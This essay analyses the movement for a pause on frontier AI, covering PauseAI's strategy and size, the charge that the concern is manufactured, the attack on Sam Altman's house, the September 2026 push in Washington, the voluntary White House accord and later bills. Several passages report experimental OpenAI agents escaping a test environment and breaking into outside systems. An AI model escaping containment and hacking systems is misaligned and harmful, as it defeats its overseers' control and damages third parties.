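Da Rui and Fournes introduce their theory with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who is briefed by a policy expert on catastrophic AI risk. She believes most of the briefing but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry from which her own government is seeking investment, and her constituents write to her about other things. They then imagine the same meeting after she has received six months of letters about AI. The briefing is no better, but the letters have made it politically feasible for her to act on it.

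The real example given for the theory, Saskia Bricmont's reply at the Brussels conference, is weak evidence because asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline. Bricmont also could not have introduced a law herself, since with few exceptions only the European Commission can propose EU legislation. Brando Benifei, another member of the Parliament, who had helped lead its work on the AI Act, was more forthcoming. After the conference, he suggested extending the Act's code of practice towards conditional limits on development above certain capability thresholds. He did so without an organised constituency behind him, though it is still only a suggestion.

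Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, thinks worry about their reputations also keeps politicians quiet. Fund managers can blame the market when everyone loses money, but clients leave a manager who loses money alone. Politicians take a similar risk when they voice a fear that still sounds eccentric, though the risk shrinks if enough respectable people say the same thing in public.

Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause:

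1. Public mandate: support is so visible that leaders gain politically by signing.
2. Elite consensus: enough experts and other influential people think a pause is the responsible choice.
3. International will: several major governments want a pause, which makes it unattractive for others to refuse.
4. Framework: the technical and legal plans are ready to use.
5. Rapid response: someone can turn a sudden event into political action before attention fades.

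PauseAI works on the public mandate, international will and rapid response, and mostly leaves the expert consensus and the drafting to others. The argument for rapid response comes from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event suddenly brings huge numbers of people into a cause. They say only a movement that already has organisers in place can make use of such a moment.

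Governments have sometimes stopped a technology without a mass movement. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that an international moratorium on human cloning came about without a strong constituency behind it, but they answer that companies and governments have much stronger incentives to continue with AI. That seems right, since nobody expected to make hundreds of billions of dollars from cloning people. These incentives make a constituency necessary, but they also give the industry more reason to fight it.

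PauseAI takes its idea of what impresses politicians from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that movements have to display four qualities:

- Worthiness: the participants seem serious and respectable.
- Unity: they ask for the same thing.
- Numbers: there are many of them.
- Commitment: they will give up time or accept costs, and will still care at the next election.

PauseAI doesn't mind if supporters send clumsy letters, because a legislator's staff count the letters and notice whether the writers made an effort. Experienced volunteers and policy groups present the arguments in person. PauseAI also uses a tool called Activoice, which lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. The tool increases the number of emails, but each one shows less commitment, so a politician can infer little from it about how the sender will vote.

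PauseAI wants to grow by having organisers train other organisers, an approach it traces to Ella Baker's work in the American civil rights movement. If ten organisers each trained one more every six months, and everyone they trained did the same, there would be 160 after two years. If a quarter of them also quit every six months, there would be only about 51. Keeping organisers therefore matters nearly as much as finding them, and PauseAI tries to keep them by giving volunteers responsibility for clearly defined work. In Germany, for example, a full-time volunteer helps each new local leader plan and publicise their group's first event, and the group then joins a monthly call with the others.

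Research on earlier movements supports the emphasis on personal contact. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Almost everyone who applied believed strongly in the cause. The main differences between those who went and those who withdrew were that those who went had friends who were also going and had organised before. A movement that grows through friendship may keep its members, but it also tends to recruit people who resemble them. Transformer reported that the crowd at the San Francisco protest of March 2026 was mostly men, nearly all of them white.

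### How large is the movement?

The clearest growth has been in London. Only Miller and one other person took part in PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. PauseAI (2026) said more than 300 people joined its march on 28 February 2026 and called the march the largest protest yet to focus on AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that about 1,000 people attended another PauseAI rally on 21 November. That figure appears to come from the organisers, and the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı mentions only hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

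If the higher figure is right, turnout more than tripled in nine months. But tens of thousands of people had signed up in September, so at most one in twenty of them came to the rally. Signing a web form takes a minute, and many of them probably live far from London. Even if all 1,000 marchers were Londoners, there would be only about 13 for each of the capital's 75 parliamentary constituencies.

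*One year of PauseAI UK* sketches a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a global pause. The November rally was ahead of this schedule, under which about 700 people would have attended. But growing from the crowd of 300 to a million would take almost 12 doublings, or until about the end of 2032. A sceptical reader pointed out that some forecasters expect AI to outperform top human experts by early 2029. A protest at that point would draw about 10,000 people at the same rate of growth.

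Protests in San Francisco have stayed small, even though the leading AI companies are based there. Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to a protest in March. About two dozen came to its rally on 17 September, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, although the danger of AI had been in the headlines for more than a week. The rally was on a Thursday morning, which probably reduced turnout.

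The broadest American action was a walkout on 20 October for an "AI freeze", organised by a new group, Irreplaceable. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that people took part in 50 cities and college campuses, including about two dozen outside OpenAI's office. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students walked out at a state college north of New York City. If those two sites were typical, the national total was about 1,000 to 3,000 people.

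Irreplaceable recruits differently from PauseAI. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it in August 2026, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including the union National Nurses United and the Women's March. These groups already have members, staff and experience of elections. So far they have done more to spread the campaign to new places than to increase the number of people taking part. The same page cites as a model the nuclear freeze rally of June 1982, which drew a million people to Central Park. That crowd was about a thousand times the size of PauseAI's in November, but the campaign still did not win a nuclear freeze.

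Supporters of MIRI's book are planning a march on Washington that people pledge to attend only if enough others do. The organisers will set a date once they have 100,000 pledges, according to the *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*. This addresses Olson's problem, since nobody has to turn up to a poorly attended march. One supporter counted a little over 1,000 pledges in mid-2026, about 1% of the target, though the news in September may have increased the total.

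The movement has done all this with very little money. PauseAI's $600,000, spread evenly over three years and fifteen countries, comes to about $13,000 per country per year, less than the cost of one employee. PauseAI US, which raises money separately, had three employees in mid-2026. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement in under two years. The French chapter offers some support for this. It has over a hundred paying members and its own staff, and started ten local groups in about six months. More money alone, however, cannot make voters prioritise the risk of extinction over everyday concerns such as rent.

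Besides numbers, the movement is weak on unity, another item on Tilly's list. At the February march Fournes told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. He presented the mix of concerns about safety, labour, art and democracy as a strength, since everyone had concluded that AI should slow down. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. A legislator could satisfy many of them with a law on copyright or data centres, without pausing AI.

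Commitment is easier to find. PauseAI's volunteers have run national chapters for years without pay, and some politicians respond to very small numbers of people. In Tasmania, one letter got a volunteer the offer of a meeting with a member of parliament.

### The charge that the concern is manufactured

Leicht thinks that building a movement could destroy the public support the field already has. In Leicht's view, politicians care about 5,000 anti-AI activists mainly because they might be a sign of a much wider mood, and care little about winning their votes. If politicians learn that a few donors paid to recruit and train the activists, they may conclude that the wider mood doesn't exist and dismiss even people who would have complained anyway.

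Leicht's evidence is the Senate's 2025 vote to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. In Leicht's account, 99 senators voted to remove it partly because they believed ordinary conservatives' opposition was genuine. Supporters of the ban could not blame a campaign by AI safety groups, because PauseAI had contributed very little compared with populists such as Steve Bannon. Trump administration officials were already tracking who funded AI safety groups, so Leicht expected them to use any evidence of organised recruitment.

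In autumn 2026, opponents did accuse the movement of being manufactured. On 21 September, the conservative blog Legal Insurrection published *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), which mocked a "small but vocal contingent" outside OpenAI and Anthropic. The charge is easier to believe when only a few people turn up in matching T-shirts, even though such a small group could hardly be a convincing imitation of public anger.

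In October, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published a more detailed case, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). Wang blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. Wang's main evidence was a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Wang traced their leaders and donors to effective altruist institutions.

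Some of these financial links are real, and the groups had disclosed them. Others are weak, such as one Guidelight leader having had an account on an effective altruism forum since 2015. None shows that the 1,300 signatories were insincere. Most petitions need someone to write the text and collect the names. Wang's own chronology also weakens the idea that campaigners created the alarm. On 21 July, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in response two days later, five days before the letter appeared.

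Leicht was therefore right that opponents would attack organised concern as fake, but following the advice to avoid movement-building would not have prevented those attacks. Wang's evidence concerns insiders, donors and a letter from company employees, all part of the kind of elite advocacy Leicht prefers. Leicht even cites Encode as an effective organisation that can avoid guilt by association. Opponents can trace the funding of AI safety groups and use it to discredit them, whether or not the public protests.

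It is harder to tell whether the accusation changed any politician's mind. Readers of Legal Insurrection and the Stanford Review were already unlikely to support a pause. The accusation would do more damage if a wavering senator repeated it to explain a vote. Dues-paying members and groups that existed before the controversy are probably the best protection, because nobody can plausibly claim that an AI safety donor created an organisation such as the nurses' union.

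### Violence and radical groups

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and, according to Transformer, posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people, with no reported connection to him, over shots fired at the house, and released them while the investigation continued.

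PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many people on social media were delighted by the attack, and some asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. Their reaction shows how much some people resent AI executives, but it doesn't help a movement that needs to look worthy in Tilly's sense. PauseAI's policy is to publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence. Da Rui and Fournes think the damage from such an association can be reversed if the group acts fast, but would otherwise be catastrophic.

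Other AI safety groups have been just as quick to distance themselves from talk of violence. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

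Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It may help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look dangerous. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement that was radical for some participants and not for others.

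Participants supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect. If the result applies to AI, a group that demands a permanent ban would make PauseAI look more moderate only if it also used more radical tactics.

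*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) found a similar pattern in real protests. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so something else that week could have caused part of the rise.

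Radical tactics usually harm the group that uses them. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff showed in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that people supported a movement less after reading about its extreme protests, largely because they identified less with the protesters. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared voting in American counties near civil rights protests of the 1960s. He found that nonviolent protests increased the Democratic share of the white vote, while violent ones reduced it and probably lost the Democrats the 1968 presidential election.

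The research therefore offers PauseAI little reassurance after the attack on Altman's house. Simpson and colleagues explicitly told participants that the moderates and radicals were separate groups. Leicht doubts that the public would see such a distinction within AI safety, where groups share donors, members and sometimes names. The suspect was not known to belong to a radical organisation that could be contrasted with PauseAI, and he had used PauseAI's own server. A legislator deciding whether to appear beside PauseAI's volunteers may remember that link more easily than the group's condemnation of the attack.

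## How the push for a slowdown in September 2026 ended in a voluntary accord

In September 2026 the pause movement got the kind of opportunity it had been preparing for. The heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slowdown, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and President Trump called the industry to the White House. Seventeen days after the first chief executive asked for a slowdown, six companies signed a voluntary accord that does not limit how fast they develop AI.

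### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied moments like this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed congressional staff, officials and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s, because he wanted to know why Washington suddenly takes up some ideas after ignoring them for years. He concluded that three things have to coincide:

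- A recognised problem: an accident, a crisis or an alarming statistic has persuaded officials that they ought to do something.
- A ready proposal: specialists have already worked out a solution that looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the politicians who would vote on it.
- A favourable political moment: the public mood, the interest groups and the people in office make action possible.

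Kingdon called this coincidence a policy window. Windows usually close quickly, when attention moves elsewhere or when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done very little. There is rarely time to start drafting a proposal once a window has opened, so the people who succeed tend to have spent years making theirs familiar.

An open policy window gets a proposal a serious hearing, but an American bill must still get past a series of veto points, which are people or bodies that can each block it.

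### The warnings and Amodei's call

The problem became harder to ignore in July, when OpenAI's experimental agents broke into outside systems and more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote to the government. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no company had solved alignment, making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk at more than 10% within ten years (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*).

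On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that spending more on safety was no longer enough. He thought AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. According to Trent, Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

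Amodei asked for a mild slowdown, in which he expected progress to "still seem fast". According to *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026), he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver that would let rival companies work together on safety. Sam Altman backed him that day and made the same commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

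Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. Both played down the danger and said that each company was responsible for its own products. Their position mattered at the end of the month because the White House wanted their signatures too.

Industries rarely announce that their own product may be too dangerous to develop at full speed. Politicians could hardly dismiss Amodei as ignorant of the technology, but they could question his motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the admission that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concluded that the government should set the pace, while opponents of regulation used the same suspicion to argue that the government should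 stay out.

### Trump and the veto

The White House answered within a day, when David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said on Saturday night that the companies calling for a slowdown were themselves the frontier and could go ahead with one. On Sunday, Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". On Monday, he called the issue a "hoax" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

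A president can veto any bill, and Congress can override the veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 Senate seats in 2026, so even if all of them wanted a pause, they would have needed 20 Republicans to help override a Republican president's veto. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, therefore thought that whichever party won the coming elections, agreement on federal regulation was nearly unimaginable until Trump's term ends in early 2029.

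Trump had few allies in this position outside his own circle. After that month's meetings at the United Nations, Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounded more open to rules. But isolation doesn't weaken a president's veto, and a movement can win over the chief executives, much of the opposition party and a majority of the public and still not overcome it.

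Some Republicans broke with him. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah wanted a much bigger federal role but ruled out a moratorium. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules itself. Only Rogers asked for anything close to a slowdown, and none of the three could bring a bill to a vote.

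### The Speaker and the calendar

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, could do that. The Speaker and the rest of the majority's leadership decide which bills reach the floor, so a bill can have majority support and still never get a vote. Members can get around the Speaker with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures, but only after a committee has held the bill for 30 legislative days. A bill introduced in late September could not have met that condition before the November elections.

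Johnson said on television on 13 September that he would call the House back to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. He also proposed a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he was firmer two days later, saying that the companies could regulate themselves and that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because America would lose its edge over China.

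Congress also had very little time, because the House planned to leave Washington at the end of that week and return in early November, after the elections. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* described a letter in which a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. They conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree about precisely how" to regulate AI. In Kingdon's terms, they were asking the House to stay in session before they had a solution to offer.

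Elections do not always stop Congress from acting quickly. In September 2008, less than two months before a presidential election, the Bush administration asked for $700 billion to rescue the banks. The House rejected the first version, but the president signed a revised bill 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the AI debate as a new test of whether Washington can move as fast as it did then and in response to Covid-19. In both crises, however, the administration wanted Congress to act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told ABC News that Congress never does anything until it has a "holy heck moment". In 2008 markets were already falling fast, while the harm that Amodei described had yet to happen.

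House leaders did find time that week for the bill on data centres' electricity costs, the Ratepayer Protection Act. Saunders reports that Gabe Evans, a Republican from the most competitive district in Colorado, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced it on 18 June. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52 to 0, and by 10 September, twelve weeks after its introduction, it was ready for a floor vote. Leaders then scheduled it under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

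The bill would only require state regulators to consider making the largest data centres pay for the equipment that serves them, and regulators could decide against it if they explained why in writing. Saunders thinks it succeeded partly because households can see what they might pay for electricity without taking a side on superintelligence. A pause would face far stronger opposition, so careful preparation alone could not have won it the same vote. But the bill's sponsors had completed the slow steps before September. They had found a partner in the other party, agreed on a text and got it through committee.

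### How the Senate talks stalled

The Senate refers most technology bills to its Commerce Committee. This gives Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs it, another way to block a bill, because he decides whether the committee holds a markup. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Committee leaders can sometimes bypass this step for an urgent measure, but usually only if the majority leader wants the bill.

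Cruz was working on a bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would have required companies to test their models for catastrophic risks and report the results. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI supported the talks more than any other company. So when Amodei's essay appeared, senior members of both parties were already working on a safety bill, though one far weaker than a pause.

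The negotiators could not finish the bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak, while Cruz insisted that a federal law address what he called a patchwork of state rules. On 15 September, Thune doubted that the bill would advance, and senators barely discussed AI at a Republican policy lunch that day. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

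Cruz needed Democratic votes because most bills require 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Democrats would have needed 13 Republicans to pass a bill of their own. The two parties therefore have to bargain, and a dispute over state laws can block a safety bill even when both say they want one.

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act during this deadlock, on 23 September. Sanders and AI experts had briefed other senators a week earlier, and several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The endorsements made the danger more credible but did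 not bring the bill closer to a vote, because Congress could not agree on a testing requirement, let alone a pause in development.

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which skips committee and debate but fails if a single senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

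Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave too much power to the board and the department and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Warner must have expected an objection, and senators often make such requests mainly to get an opponent to say no in public. The White House released its own answer a few hours later.

### The administration's reasons

Trump and his allies gave several reasons for refusing to regulate, mainly competition with China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump said in Ireland, and on 29 September he told reporters that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. If that is true, the country in front gives up its advantage by slowing down. The argument is strongest against a pause that binds only American companies. It is weaker against rules on testing or reporting, which might delay a company by weeks in a race that Trump said America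 was leading "by a lot".

Trump also expected enormous benefits from AI. At an event that morning, he promised never to stifle a technology that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Amodei shares much of this hope and wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The two disagree about how likely something is to go badly wrong first.

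A third reason was that the government already had enough power. Trump wrote that it had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory authority over the companies, and later mentioned the Justice Department and the FBI. Existing law covers a person who uses AI to commit fraud or break into a computer. It fits the July incident less well, because the main federal law against hacking generally applies only to someone who acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI's agents got out without anyone telling them to.

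Sacks's reason was the hardest for the companies to answer. In his view, if they believed that development was going too fast, they could slow down without a law, and there was no need to force their competitors to do the same. Many investors close to the administration suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would protect their position. There was some evidence that companies could slow down voluntarily. Altman said on 29 September that OpenAI was already pacing itself, "which includes sometimes not training a model", and the company had halted the release of a new model the day before. But the New York Times also reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

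Sacks's advice works only for a company willing to fall behind, and it does nothing about rivals that don't share its worries, which is why Amodei wanted coordination. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the biggest share sales in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their profits. When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust the executives to do so, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

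### What the companies signed

Trump had lunch with the executives on 29 September and then published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch, but neither company signed it.

The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. It lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

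1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
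4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

The accord has no deadlines, but the White House has since added some. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on 31 December could spend a month with no agreed minimum to check the company against.

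These commitments could do some good. An outside auditor might notice a weak test environment before a model escapes from it, and directors who have received a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance. The accord also covers training, so a company cannot avoid the controls by keeping a model for internal use. But none of the four layers limits how powerful a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one. The table compares the accord with a pause on the five questions a pause law must settle.

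| Question | A pause | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Forbids training above a stated level | Forbids no model and sets no limit on training |
| Authority | A government or international agency decides | Each company decides, under its own board |
| Detection | Inspectors check chips, data centres and records | Internal staff and an auditor hired by the company |
| Penalties | Fines, prison or dissolution | None |
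| Ending | Training resumes when stated conditions are met | Training never stops |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It may also have slight legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and investors can sue over false statements in a share offering. A company could therefore be sued for falsely claiming to have hired an auditor, but openly refusing to hire one would only break a promise.

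The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed the weakness of this kind of arrangement in accounting. Enron had internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee on its board, but it still hid its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. In 2002, Congress required top executives to personally certify their companies' accounts and created a public board to inspect auditors. The accord has no equivalent of that board, though Warner's AI Safety Board might have become one.

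AI companies had made similar voluntary promises in July 2023, when seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised President Biden that they would have outsiders test their models before release. The 2026 accord adds oversight by directors and responds to the recent hacking incidents. It does not include the coordinated slowdown or the antitrust waiver that Amodei had wanted.

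Amodei signed it anyway and told reporters it was "a start". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published in November, proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Sacks treated the matter as largely settled and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Johnson, who had come to the lunch, spoke approvingly of the companies' principles and promised only that Congress would keep deliberating. This fits Kingdon's account of how policy windows close. Once the president and the industry had announced a solution, politicians who preferred to do nothing could point to it to justify their inaction.

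Trump also told reporters that the executives had agreed to help with local opposition to data centres by supporting schools or reducing energy costs. Like the Ratepayer Protection Act, this addressed a grievance that voters could describe and local groups had organised around, whereas the four layers were the response to people who feared extinction.

### Three new proposals in December

The debate in Congress continued after the accord. By 4 December, members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer (December 2026) compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

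The revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sets no binding federal safety standards. In September she was promoting a bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. That provision put off some AI safety groups and Democrats. The revised act leaves stronger state laws in place, which may please them, but Republicans such as Cruz have demanded an override as a condition of any federal law.

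Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is stricter than anything in the accord, but approval at release comes late for a model that is already dangerous during training or testing.

The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to what the pause movement wants. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which amounts to a legal power to impose a slowdown. So far it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened on the day the new Congress opens in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. Many people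 in the movement think that could be too late.

The other bills also have little time left. Every bill that has not passed, including the Sanders-Casar bill, expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they have to start over with the committees.

### What the pause movement had ready

The movement had helped make the problem familiar, but the escaped agents, the employees' warnings and Amodei's essay created the political opportunity. In the following weeks, the movement's public activity was mostly recruitment and protest. The surge of new supporters was in Britain, so they could not vote in congressional elections. The September protests in San Francisco were small, and the October walkout came three weeks after the accord.

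The push did have a bill and sponsors in Washington. Sanders and Casar announced the bill nine days before Amodei's essay, which was lucky timing. But the successful proposals Kingdon studied had usually circulated for years, and this one had not had a hearing or a committee vote. Both sponsors also came from the left of the minority party. Republicans who were open to a slowdown, such as Rogers, had no bill from their own party that would impose one.

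Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, already had a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut a model down. Lobbyists could have brought them a short amendment to halt further training whenever a company's model broke into an outside system. The amendment would have fallen far short of a general pause, but it would have addressed the incident people were talking about and been easier for a Republican to defend than a ban on superintelligence.

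Trahan, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, all spoke at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington on 15 September. The audience would have been a natural place to seek support from both parties, but an amendment takes weeks of private meetings, and the House was about to leave Washington.

Even with perfect preparation, the movement almost certainly could not have won a binding pause that month. Johnson had rejected a moratorium and controlled the House floor, and Trump could have vetoed any bill that passed. Better drafting would not have changed either man's mind about China. A well-organised constituency might have made refusal politically riskier, especially for Republicans in close races, but nobody could have built one between 12 September and the recess.

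Smaller gains were more plausible. The companies had asked for an antitrust waiver and Congress already had a bill to grant it, so a coalition of companies and campaigners could have pressed for a vote on that bill alone. The accord was also open to influence, since the White House produced it quickly and the companies wanted something to sign. Campaigners could have asked Amodei and Altman, who had just called for a slowdown, to insist that auditors publish their findings or that a serious incident trigger a temporary halt. They might have failed, because Huang and Zuckerberg, who had played down the danger, also had to sign, as did a president who disliked the idea.

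On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", and the accord uses the term in that sense (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). This also made the movement's task slightly harder, because campaigners who ask officials to ban superintelligence may now have to explain first that they don't mean all AI.

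## What elections and campaign money delivered in 2026

When a president, a Speaker or a committee chairman blocks a bill, its supporters can try to replace them at the next election. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Americans elected all 435 House members and about a third of the Senate. These were the first general elections in which super PACs set up to influence AI policy spent tens of millions of dollars, though none of them campaigned for a pause.

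### How campaign money is meant to change policy

Campaign money can help elect an ally or defeat an opponent. It can also deter other politicians, who see what happened to a colleague. Deterrence is by far the cheapest method. Spending $8 million on every House seat would cost about $3.5 billion, but spending $8 million to defeat one prominent critic may make the other 434 members more careful.

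Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, raised a huge fund. It attacked candidates who wanted strict rules, and it rewarded friendly ones in both parties. It spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Its advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, but politicians still knew who had paid for them. The following year Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar.

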